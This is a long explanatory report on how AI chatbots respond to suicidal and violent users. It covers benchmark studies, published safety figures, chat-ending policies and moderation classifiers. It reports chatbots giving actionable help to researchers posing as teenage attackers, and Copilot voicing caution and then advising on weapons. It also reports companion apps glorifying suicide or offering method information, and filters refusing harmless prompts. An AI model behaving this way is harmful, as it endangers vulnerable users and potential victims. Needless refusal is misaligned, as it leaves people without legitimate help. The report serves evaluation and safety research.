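VERA-MH, which Belli and colleagues developed mainly at the mental health company Spring Health, tests chatbots with 100 fictional people. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, thirty at medium risk, thirty at low risk and ten at no risk. A language model plays each person in two conversations of up to 30 turns. Another model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, nearly all of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious harms. The questions cover five topics: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, is supportive, and keeps to the limits of an AI. The first "yes" to a harmful behaviour or an important omission determines the rating for that topic, so developers can see what went wrong. Clinicians who rated conversations this way had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, and model graders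 agreed with them about equally well.

Belli and colleagues ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. Rein and colleagues report that a related study by many of the same researchers found the same gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it.

A chatbot loses marks on VERA-MH if it doesn't follow up signs of suicide risk with clarifying questions, but Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 discourages safety assessment questions. A Claude app that followed its prompt perfectly would therefore score badly on this topic, and the low mark would reflect a disagreement about good practice rather than a mistake. In practice, VERA-MH tests the models directly, without the app's prompt. It also scores only the text of the reply, so a crisis banner on the screen earns no credit.

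In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), from the testing company Vals AI and Stanford University, looked at what happens when a teenager resists. They began with 106 scenarios that clinicians had written about users aged 13 to 17. A simulated teenager talks to a chatbot until the conversation reaches a fork, for instance when the chatbot suggests telling a parent. The researchers then copy the conversation and continue it in separate versions, such as one in which the teenager agrees and another in which the teenager says no. Everything before the fork is identical, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from the teenager's response. Testing 983 variants and 18 chatbots, each with and without an added prompt, produced 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges.

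A grading model checked the chatbots against 22 criteria. The overall failure rate was 43.3%, but it fell to 24.9% when an added prompt gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid fostering dependence. These rates make a bad conversation look more likely than it is for a user, because a chatbot that failed a criterion in any version of a scenario was counted as failing it for the whole scenario. The criteria also cover much besides suicide, including medical advice and romantic roleplay.

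Without the prompt, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the prompt, they ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. For some popular providers, Mock and colleagues chose settings close to the free versions, which teenagers are more likely to use, so the ranking doesn't necessarily compare each company's best model.

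The prompt worked best on behaviour that it described, such as emotional dependence, where failures fell from 54% to 15%. But when a teenager only hinted at suicide, chatbots still failed to respond properly in 52% of cases, and failures to respond to self-harm stayed close to 75%. Telling a chatbot to send teenagers in danger to a crisis line doesn't help if it misses the hint. Chatbots recognise risk well mainly when the user is explicit. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on tests by the research group Transluce, likewise mentions other research in which leading chatbots were improving at detecting overt suicidal intent but struggled with subtle cues over longer periods.

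Chatbots failed more often when teenagers pushed back. When a teenager put emotional pressure on a chatbot that had set a limit, failures without the added prompt rose by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for diagnosing mental illness and 9.7 for advice on medication. The prompt reduced these increases, but failures over diagnosis still rose by 9.9 points. When a teenager turned down outside help, failures over emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and 1.6 with it.

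Mock and colleagues also read the reasoning that nine of the chatbots wrote before replying, which allowed a more direct look at the step from recognition to action:

| What the chatbot's reasoning contained | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| The risk went unnoticed | 66% |
| It noticed the risk but did not plan every action needed | 58% |
| It noticed the risk and planned every action needed | 14% |

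Noticing a risk made little difference unless the chatbot also planned what to do about it. In 6% of cases a chatbot noticed the risk but chose to skip or postpone a required step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. Respecting a refusal is reasonable up to a point, but a clinician would usually raise the subject again later. These percentages are approximate, because written reasoning can leave out part of what influenced a reply and a model again did the labelling.

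Mock and colleagues report that their grader matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgements, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. They could compare only 58 judgements on whether a reply was good enough, and agreement on those was 0.66 on a scale similar to kappa. Comparisons between versions of the same conversation are more dependable than the absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will tend to be so in both versions.

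### Companion apps compared with general assistants

Most of these tests send text straight to a model. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, researchers at Singapore's media regulator and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI used the public apps instead, so their results include the effects of any prompts and filters the companies had added. They held 960 conversations of 20 turns with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants. A language model played six people, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. It played each person at two stages of a crisis: thinking about suicide without a plan, and planning it.

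A grading model checked conversations for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs, discouraging human contact or glorifying suicide. The researchers then calculated the share of conversations with at least five instances. This share was between 85.0% and 92.5% for the three Character.AI characters, and highest for the one presented as a therapist. It was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 76.7% for Replika, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 still had at least one harmful instance in nearly half of their conversations.

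Grok is the clearest example of a chatbot that recognised risk but still responded harmfully. It fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and produced five or more harmful instances in about the same share. When the user moved on to planning, GPT-5.5's share of seriously harmful conversations fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. At the planning stage, 70.8% of conversations with companion apps contained glorification, encouragement to go further or information about methods. The companion apps also referred users to crisis help far less often than the general assistants did.

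The grading in this test is less reliable than in the others. GPT-5.4 graded every conversation, including those of GPT-5.5, a closely related model. Six outside experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour but didn't check the grades. The gap between GPT-5.5 (20 of 120 conversations) and Claude (12 of 120) is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between those two and the companion apps is far too wide to be explained by problems with the grading.

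### Anthropic's results from one model to the next

Anthropic has published figures on suicide and self-harm for a series of models. It tested these four without the system prompt:

| Model | Appropriate replies to clearly risky single messages | Refusals of harmless requests | Appropriate in multi-turn tests | Appropriate when continuing troubled real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 0% | 56% | 36% |
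| Haiku 4.5 | 99.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.075% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 0.075% | 86% | 91% |

An outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, gives multi-turn scores of 94% for that model and 64% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's score is much lower than Opus 4.5's, while Mythos Preview's, only months later, is the highest yet. The summary links the jump to updated graders, which checked whether Claude referred users to crisis help and how it presented its role as an AI. Part of the change may therefore come from the measurement. Revising the test with every model can improve the test, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the models are improving.

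Anthropic's system cards also show that newer, more capable models aren't always safer. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed on suicide and self-harm. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, called the results for harmful requests in general "mixed". Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

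In both cards, Anthropic reports that the system prompt improved the model's responses. For example, Anthropic warns in the June card that the model on its own may still refer people with eating disorders to a helpline that no longer exists, but the prompt in its apps points them to a working one. Anthropic encourages developers who build on the model to add comparable safeguards.

Tests that leave out the system prompt and the crisis banner probably make Anthropic's own app look less safe than it is. They may be more accurate for other companies' products that use the model without them.

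### Refusals of harmless questions

In Anthropic's tests, models now refuse almost no harmless requests on subjects such as research into suicide prevention. The rate is 0.075%, or about one request in 1,300. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model across all sensitive subjects, and in September that Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused. Anthropic wrote the test requests itself, and real users may phrase theirs in ways that its staff didn't think of. Still, the results differ greatly from those in 2025, when RAND's researchers couldn't get Gemini to give them a national suicide statistic.

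DistressBench also indicates that models don't fall back on blanket refusals when a person in crisis sends an alarming message. The models scored 70.7% when the user's intent to do harm was explicit and 71.6% when it was vague. Some small models still refuse often, as Goel and colleagues found with Phi-4-mini. The opposite fault now deserves some attention in leading models, because Anthropic noted that Opus 5's replies tend to be longer and more detailed than is desirable in some conversations about harm reduction.

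### Whether users are better off

None of these tests follows a real person after the conversation ends. Rein and colleagues don't claim that their scores are linked to real-world harm, and Belli and colleagues designed VERA-MH to measure whether a chatbot is safe, not whether it helps. Mock and colleagues had clinicians judge whether the simulated teenagers sounded real, but didn't ask any teenagers.

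A high-scoring reply may not lead to a good outcome. For example, it may include every recommended resource but drive away someone who is afraid of hospital. A reply that loses marks for naming no service may still help by keeping a lonely person talking until a friend wakes up. Clinicians' judgement is the best available guide to which happens more often, but clinical advice conflicts with company policy on some questions, such as whether a chatbot should ask directly about suicide.

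A company could investigate that question by randomly giving users who had agreed to take part one of two replies that clinicians consider equally acceptable, one with the direct question and one without. A few days later, it could ask them how they were and whether they had contacted anyone. Suicide is too rare for such a trial to count deaths, so it would have to measure distress and help-seeking. It would also be hard to get meaningful consent from people in a crisis, so the company would probably have to ask for it long before users need help.

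## How assistants answer violent statements and questions about violence

Most people who write to an assistant about violence probably have no plan to hurt anyone. They are angry or frightened, trying to understand something in the news, or writing a thriller. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it trains ChatGPT to recognise when a conversation starts to move towards threats or real planning. The companies' public rules are fairly specific about requests that would help an attacker but offer much less guidance on how to talk to somebody who is furious.

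### From anger to planning

Requests for help with an attack are the simplest case, at least when the user admits the purpose, and OpenAI's rule is to refuse them. In an example from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not if the user says they want the knife to kill their sister. Claude can then respond to the stated wish to do harm, and it may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the user claims to have been joking. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app rule out instructions for dangerous activities, including guides to building weapons.

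Suppose a user writes, "I could kill my brother, he sold Dad's watch." None of these rules forbids anger at a named person, and it is sensible for the assistant to ask what happened. The name alone adds little reason for concern, since people are usually angry at somebody in particular. It matters more if the user then asks where the brother will be on Friday night. That question is normally harmless, but here the answer could lead an attacker to a victim, so the assistant should decline and say why.

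Many people who have been humiliated imagine revenge, and few of them act on it. An assistant can talk about the humiliation without embellishing the fantasy. But a fantasy can turn into a rehearsal for violence. Mother Jones (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal story about a Texas teenager who spent hours asking ChatGPT to create scenarios in which he attacked his school, and it did. OpenAI knows of no violence by him since, and he may have been planning an attack or only imagining one. ChatGPT shouldn't have supplied the scenarios in either case.

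Intrusive thoughts are different, because the person doesn't want them and is usually horrified by them. A new mother may keep picturing herself hurting her baby. Such thoughts are a familiar symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and don't normally mean she wants to do it. It would help her to learn that they are common and treatable. However, people with OCD often seek reassurance compulsively, and an assistant can keep giving it for hours, so a good reply should also encourage her to get treatment. OpenAI's April statement doesn't mention intrusive thoughts.

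Someone who fears being attacked may ask about weapons, locks or the habits of a violent ex-partner, and can sound a lot like an attacker. The assistant should help this person make a safety plan and contact a domestic violence service or the police. But it has only the user's account, and some stalkers describe themselves as the victim, so helping someone stay away from a dangerous person is much safer than helping them locate that person.

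OpenAI has ChatGPT answer questions about history and other factual subjects but leave out operational detail. Most novelists can work within the same limit, because a killer can be believable without enough detail for readers to copy him. Google is stricter about fiction in one respect. Its Gemini guidelines exclude gratuitous violence even in invented stories, although they make some allowance for artistic and educational purposes.

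### Withholding help and calming the person

An assistant replying to someone who may be violent must withhold practical help with the violence and should also try to calm the person. The same applies to a suicidal user, and much of the approach is the same. The assistant can acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the plan, ask directly what the person intends to do, and encourage them to contact someone they trust.

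A threat assessment expert who spoke anonymously to Mother Jones said this might work because young mass shooters in particular are often highly ambivalent about killing others and themselves. According to the expert, decades of case investigations show that it helps to ask such a person what is wrong, show care and, at the right moment, urge them to tell an adult about their thoughts. A chatbot that only refuses does none of this. But the expert saw no evidence that chatbots can currently respond adequately in such a situation.

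The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, emphasizes refusal instead. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that requests from would-be attackers "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. The two positions are compatible if the chatbot refuses only the practical help, but they conflict if refusing also means ending the conversation, as it does under the crime policy that Yuan and colleagues used in training.

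OpenAI's public statement in April leans towards refusal in response to violence. It describes refusing, detecting, banning and reporting, and presents de-escalation as a goal only for users in distress or at risk of self-harm.

Some of this difference is justified. An assistant can be wholly on a suicidal user's side, but with a violent user it also has to consider the possible victim. It must therefore withhold more, including facts that are harmless in most conversations, such as a colleague's working hours. Sympathy is also riskier, because telling an angry user "You deserved better from him" may comfort them but may also confirm a grievance that is pushing them towards an attack.

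Asking users directly whether they have a plan can have different consequences for suicide and violence. If a suicidal user says they have a plan, the assistant will probably urge them more strongly to get help. If a user says they have a plan to kill a neighbour, OpenAI may tell the police. The assistant should still ask, because a possible victim's life is at stake and the answer may show that there is no plan. But it shouldn't coax someone into talking by implying that nobody else will ever read the conversation.

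### What happened when researchers posed as attackers

CCDH and CNN ran the best-known test of these replies, which Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes. In November and December 2025, researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and tested ten popular chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. They included clues to the user's motives in the prompts, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of "incels", an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. The conversation as a whole therefore gave reason to suspect the user before the practical questions came.

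On average, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. ChatGPT did so in 61%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, a reprint of a Guardian report. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, which accounts for most of the 12% average. If each chatbot counted equally toward that average, the other nine discouraged violence only about 5% of the time. My AI, for example, refused one request without discouraging violence. It described itself as a harmless assistant and wrote that it couldn't provide information about buying guns, but it didn't address the user's state of mind. Claude often added a crisis helpline to its refusals.

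Some chatbots helped users even after flagging the danger. Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about weapons. Character.AI went further and encouraged violence in seven cases.

In response, Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem. Google said that the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powers Gemini, and that some of the replies were appropriate. OpenAI called the researchers' methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to better detect and refuse violent requests.

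I take the result seriously as a description of late 2025, but not as a measure of how chatbots behave now. The test was also one-sided, because a chatbot that refused every question about guns, including a hunter's, would have got a perfect score. Some of the assistance, such as a map of a school campus, was probably easy to find elsewhere, but that only partly excuses the chatbots. A chatbot that provides a map after a boy has hinted at a massacre has failed to connect the request with the hint, and has missed a chance to ask him what is wrong.

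A much smaller test suggests that ChatGPT's problems lasted into 2026. On 14 April, a Mother Jones reporter who has studied mass shootings for 14 years simulated planning one in ChatGPT's voice mode. The safeguards held in his first attempt. In his second, ChatGPT gave extensive practical advice and a lot of encouragement over about 20 minutes before it became cautious again. The reporter almost said, but never stated outright, that he meant to kill people. The threat assessment expert reviewed the whole exchange, called the results "very disturbing" and judged the safeguards sporadic at best.

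One reporter's conversation can't show how often this happens, voice mode may behave differently from text, and the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the test shows the failure was still possible months after OpenAI had promised improvements. OpenAI declined to answer questions about the test, including whether its systems had flagged the account. Two weeks later the company published its April statement. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, criticised the statement for not naming any of the real attacks linked to ChatGPT, such as the Florida State University shooting.

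Evidence from real users is even scarcer, and the low rate of discouragement in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* comes from conversations that had already gone badly. General safety benchmarks include requests for help with violent crime but mostly check whether the model refuses. There seems to be no public equivalent of DistressBench for violence, with threat assessment professionals grading whole replies, including the attempt to calm the person. Assistants might do badly on such a test, since de-escalation was already a weak point in DistressBench.

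### OpenAI's new limits

On 30 October 2026, in the post that disclosed more than 200 police referrals in a quarter, OpenAI announced four changes to how ChatGPT deals with violence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describe them in detail:

| Change | Whom it affects | When it applies |
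|---|---|---|
| Less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out | Everyone | Whatever the reason for asking |
| More caution with information that someone could misuse | Everyone | After warning signs of violence in recent chats |
| Less practical information about weapons and security systems | Teenagers | Even when the question seems harmless |
| Ending the chat, and possibly pausing the account after several such endings | Everyone | When a user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone |

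ChatGPT will not reconstruct past attacks, including what weapons an attacker used and how they got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did, even when other websites have this information. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, or how to spot warning signs.

OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs that will make ChatGPT more cautious. This makes the rule hard for outsiders to assess, although a would-be attacker could learn from a precise public list what to avoid. The company is working on applying the same caution to anyone it predicts is under 18, whether or not their chats show such signs.

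OpenAI needs to know which users are teenagers to apply its limits for them. Since August 2026, it has automatically moved users into a teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. ChatGPT's rules for teenagers already prohibited help with violence and limited help with finding or obtaining weapons, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI has published no figures on how often it makes this mistake.

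OpenAI said the new safeguards would begin rolling out "in the next few weeks" but gave no date for any of them. By early December it didn't appear to have announced launching any of them. Age prediction and alerts to parents were already running. The alerts, which began in July, tell parents with linked accounts when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI is still working on similar alerts for paused accounts.

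EconoTimes reported on the same day that OpenAI had also rewritten its broader guidance for its models around human intent and five values, and that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

### What the limits cost

The limit on past attacks makes sense because some attackers study and imitate earlier ones. In the Mother Jones test, the reporter mentioned past school massacres while asking about weapons, and ChatGPT treated this as an ordinary shopping question. A rule that ignores the user's reason for asking is also harder to get around, since ChatGPT can't check whether a user who claims to be a historian is one.

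But the rule also affects every real historian. How attackers got their weapons is a central question in debates about gun laws, and a legislator's assistant who wants to compare twenty past shootings will get less help from ChatGPT than before. So will a journalist checking whether an attack was the deadliest of its kind. Both can use official inquiries and news archives instead, so they mostly lose time. That seems acceptable if OpenAI applies the rule narrowly. The harm would be much greater if "mass attacks" came to include wartime massacres, because historians often disagree about the weapons used and the number of dead.

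Novelists are more likely to be hindered by poorly targeted filters than by the written rules. A filter that reacts to words such as "knife" and "blood" will stop many crime writers but few careful attackers. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that an update to Google's app in late August made it refuse harmless creative writing because it reacted to isolated words. The app's rating in Google's store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. User complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens, and these concern filtering in general, not only violence.

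The limit on discussing security systems with teenagers may sometimes make them less safe. A girl who is afraid of her mother's ex-boyfriend might reasonably ask how a door alarm works. OpenAI says that teenagers can still get help with preventing violence, seeking support and reaching a trusted adult. For most of them, that help is better than information about alarms, but it is less useful to a girl without a trusted adult.

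People with intrusive thoughts could be harmed the most. Someone with OCD may return to the same violent image every night for weeks, and software could easily mistake this for fixation. If ChatGPT then ends the chat, the person may see this as confirmation of their worst fear, that they are dangerous, and may decide not to tell a doctor either. OpenAI could reduce the harm by training ChatGPT to distinguish horror at a thought from attraction to it, which clinicians do partly by asking how the person feels about the thought.

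### Whether to end the conversation

OpenAI developed the chat-ending feature with mental health and violence prevention experts, and the case for it is reasonable. Threat assessment professionals told Mother Jones about high-risk cases in which a chatbot's flattery and tactical advice had fuelled users' delusions and sped up their planning. Since safety training can become less effective in long conversations, a chatbot that has begun to encourage a user's obsession may not stop on its own. Ending the chat at least stops it from making things worse, and the interruption may give an angry person time to cool down.

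However, the person may have nobody else to talk to. If young attackers are often ambivalent, ending the conversation gives up a chance to appeal to the part of them that doesn't want to go through with it. The user can also move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Under OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec*, the assistant should never quit a conversation with a suicidal user, and some people who fixate on violence are also suicidal.

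Anthropic made a different choice in August 2025. It gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive chats, but directed them not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The two companies disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking in a dangerous moment, and neither has published evidence that its approach calms people down.

Whether the assistant should end the conversation probably depends on what the user is doing. If someone keeps asking for attack scenarios and attempts to redirect them have failed, ending it seems right, because continuing would give them little except more material. A user who is raging about a former boss but isn't asking for practical help should normally be able to go on. In both cases the assistant's last message matters, because it is the final chance to name a person or service the user could contact.

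OpenAI concedes that it is still working out how to recognise warning signs reliably and "when and how to intervene". Its first Community Safety Report might contain some evidence, but Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing even the number of chats that ChatGPT ends. To judge the feature, outsiders would also need to know how many of the users whose chats were ended were dangerous, and what they did afterwards.

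## How classifiers detect both risks in messages and conversations

Chatbot companies came late to this kind of detection. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. By that November, the company was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Much of the technology comes from content moderation, which social media companies developed to decide whether a post breaks a rule. Judging whether a user is in danger, or is a danger to someone else, is a different task, and the usual moderation categories don't fit it very well.

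### From text to a score

Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, such as messages that do or don't express an intention to self-harm. Its accuracy depends heavily on the quality of those examples. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) tested how well several models' internal activity separated self-harm from other text in two datasets. Scores differed between the datasets by 0.12 to 0.17 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probably because the texts were chosen and labelled differently.

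Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full instructions for Llama Guard 4, a language model used as a classifier. The model receives a list of unsafe categories, the conversation and an instruction to assess only the last message. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories that apply. To get a number instead, a developer can use the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first word. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for the previous version, describes this method.

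OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that gives each of 13 categories its own score between 0 and 1. The developer can then set a threshold for each category:

flag category *c* if *score*(*c*) ≥ *threshold*(*c*)

The score measures the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category. A score of 0.9 for self-harm intent doesn't mean the user has a 90% chance of self-harming, or is in more danger than someone whose message scores 0.6. A blunt remark can score higher than a veiled goodbye. Some services try to measure seriousness separately. For example, Microsoft's *harm categories* include severity levels for both self-harm and violence. OpenAI warns that developers may need to reset their thresholds when it upgrades the model, because the same message may then get a different score.

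### What the categories cover

A message can mention a dangerous subject, express the writer's own intent or ask for instructions. OpenAI's moderation labels separate these three things for self-harm but not for violence:

| What the text contains | Label for suicide and self-harm | Closest label for violence |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Self-harm | Violence, or graphic violence |
| The writer's own intent | Self-harm intent | None; threatening harassment comes closest |
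| Instructions or advice | Self-harm instructions | Illicit violent |

The threatening harassment label covers harassing language that also includes violence or serious harm towards a target. An insult with a threat fits this definition well. A calm message from someone who says they have decided to hurt their manager may not be harassment, although it is more worrying than most insults. The illicit violent label covers advice on breaking the law that also refers to violence or getting a weapon.

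The self-harm labels that OpenAI offers to developers also have a gap, since they don't clearly include a person who wishes they had never been born but has no plan to act. The intent label covers people who are harming themselves or intend to, and the general label covers text that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. ChatGPT's own classifiers may use different labels.

Accuracy also varies between labels. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and sensitivity across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The model scored 0.875 for violence and 0.841 for self-harm as subjects, and 0.826 for self-harm intent. It scored 0.725 for illicit violent content, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment, the lowest of all 13 labels. Rare categories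 tend to score lower on this measure, and the tests date from September 2024, so small differences mean little. But the score for threatening harassment, the label closest to violent intent, is too low to rely on that label alone.

Llama Guard 4 uses a list of hazards based on *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The list has separate categories for violent crimes and for suicide and self-harm. According to project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's documentation, both cover responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" the harm. These definitions work much better for checking the chatbot's answers than for finding users in distress, since someone who admits to suicidal thoughts isn't encouraging anything. Threats come under non-violent crimes, alongside fraud and theft. Meta lets developers rewrite the category descriptions, and anyone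 looking for people at risk would probably need to.

*Opir* (2026) presents a classifier with much finer labels. Its suicide labels include ideation, a plan, a request for means, a farewell message and the aftermath of an attempt. Its violence labels include threats against schools and workplaces and the planning of an attack, but most cover instructions, weapons or propaganda. The suicide labels therefore give more information about the writer's state.

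### One message, several scores

Suppose a user writes, "I can't do this any more, and they'll all be sorry." The writer may be suicidal, planning revenge or about to quit a job. The table gives invented scores for the message alone and after each of three possible earlier messages:

| Label | Message alone | After "I'm handing in my notice tomorrow." | After "I've written everyone a goodbye letter." | After "They humiliated me. On Monday I'll make them pay." |
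|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Violence | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

Suppose the company sets three thresholds. A crisis banner appears if the score for self-harm intent reaches 0.40. The assistant replies more cautiously if the score for either self-harm intent or threatening harassment reaches 0.30. A person reviews the conversation if either score reaches 0.80. The banner's threshold can be fairly low because an unnecessary banner does little harm, whereas an unnecessary review exposes a private conversation to a stranger.

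On its own, the message produces a banner and a cautious reply. After the resignation, it produces neither. After the goodbye letter or the threat about Monday, the system shows the banner, replies cautiously and sends the conversation to a reviewer, who would be looking at very different dangers in the two cases. The user who made the threat also sees a crisis banner because each label has its own score, and both can be high at once. That seems right, since a person planning revenge may also be suicidal.

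A classifier that read only the latest message would give all three users the scores in the first column. It would show an unnecessary banner to the user who is resigning from a job, and would not send either of the other two to a reviewer. Lowering the review threshold for threats to 0.30 would send the person planning revenge to a reviewer, but it would also send the other two as possible attackers. A classifier that also reads the earlier message can distinguish the three users without any change to the thresholds.

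The meaning of a flag also depends on what the company wanted to detect. Anthropic designed its suicide and self-harm detection to recognise moments when support resources may be helpful, deliberately including fiction with strong themes of suicide and requests for help with someone else's distress. Flagging a novelist or a worried flatmate is therefore correct, even if both are well. This breadth makes sense for a banner that offers support resources, but the same flag would be poor evidence that a user is suicidal, and a company shouldn't reuse it for a decision that depends on that.

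### From word lists to human reviewers

Running the most careful check on every message would be slow and expensive, so companies combine cheap methods with expensive ones. The cheapest are hash-matching and blocklists of known terms or addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes using outside blocklists against child sexual abuse material. Lists are much less useful for what people write about themselves, because that text is usually new. A list containing "kill" would flag both an angry tenant and a programmer who wants to kill a process.

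Small classifiers can score messages as they arrive. Anthropic describes its suicide and self-harm classifier as a small model that scans active conversations. Even small classifiers can add delay and memory use, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting organised with Columbia University. When a developer uses OpenAI's moderation model to check a reply that appears word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole reply is ready, too late to stop the user from reading the beginning.

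Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can assess a conversation more carefully but take longer. Human review comes last and is needed because, as OpenAI acknowledges, automated systems may miss intent or nuance.

Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, combines some of these layers. A fast model flags messages that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks them to remove false alarms. If the second model confirms the risk, a banner appears and the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. All this runs independently of the model that talks to the user.

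*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with the chatbot Ash, from users who had agreed to share them for research. A language model judged each conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed those that the model flagged but the safety classifier hadn't. They confirmed 80 conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. In the September half of the sample, the classifier caught at most 87% of the cases the audit found, and that assumes all its flags were correct. The chatbot itself, which acts as a second safety layer, had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations.

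The audit also shows how staffing can determine a threshold. In September, researchers sent a conversation to the clinicians if it was flagged in at least one of four runs. The clinicians received 276 conversations, 231 of which contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They couldn't keep up, so for December the researchers required three flags out of four. The clinicians then received 68 conversations, of which 33 were false alarms.

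Several of the researchers work for Slingshot, but the method is better than most because it includes a blind check of 600 randomly chosen conversations. Clinicians found six real cases among them, and the language model had flagged all six. With so few cases, the model's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

### Carrying a concern into later conversations

A system that reads only the current conversation will miss a warning that the user gave in another one last week. OpenAI's safety summaries, announced on 14 May 2026, are meant to address this problem. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in forensic psychology and suicide prevention, advised on when to create notes, how much context to include and how long ChatGPT should consider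 it.

A user might write on Tuesday that they can't see a reason to live, and on Thursday ask a factual question that would be harmless from anyone else. With a note about Tuesday's message, ChatGPT can withhold a dangerous detail and ask how the user is. The same system would carry over a threat against a colleague to later conversations. OpenAI says the notes aren't a general memory of the user. It hasn't published how long they last, and in its announcement it doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct them.

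OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations:

| Test | Improvement for suicide and self-harm | Improvement for harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The percentages measure how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. Results within one conversation mostly reflect new training on context, because safety summaries are meant to connect separate conversations.

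OpenAI left out the starting rates, as it did with its October 2025 figures, so a 50% gain could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. In long conversations, responses about harm to others improved by just 16%, perhaps because ChatGPT already handled those conversations well, or because the new training worked less well for violence. OpenAI also didn't give the number of test conversations or say how often ChatGPT became cautious with someone who posed no risk.

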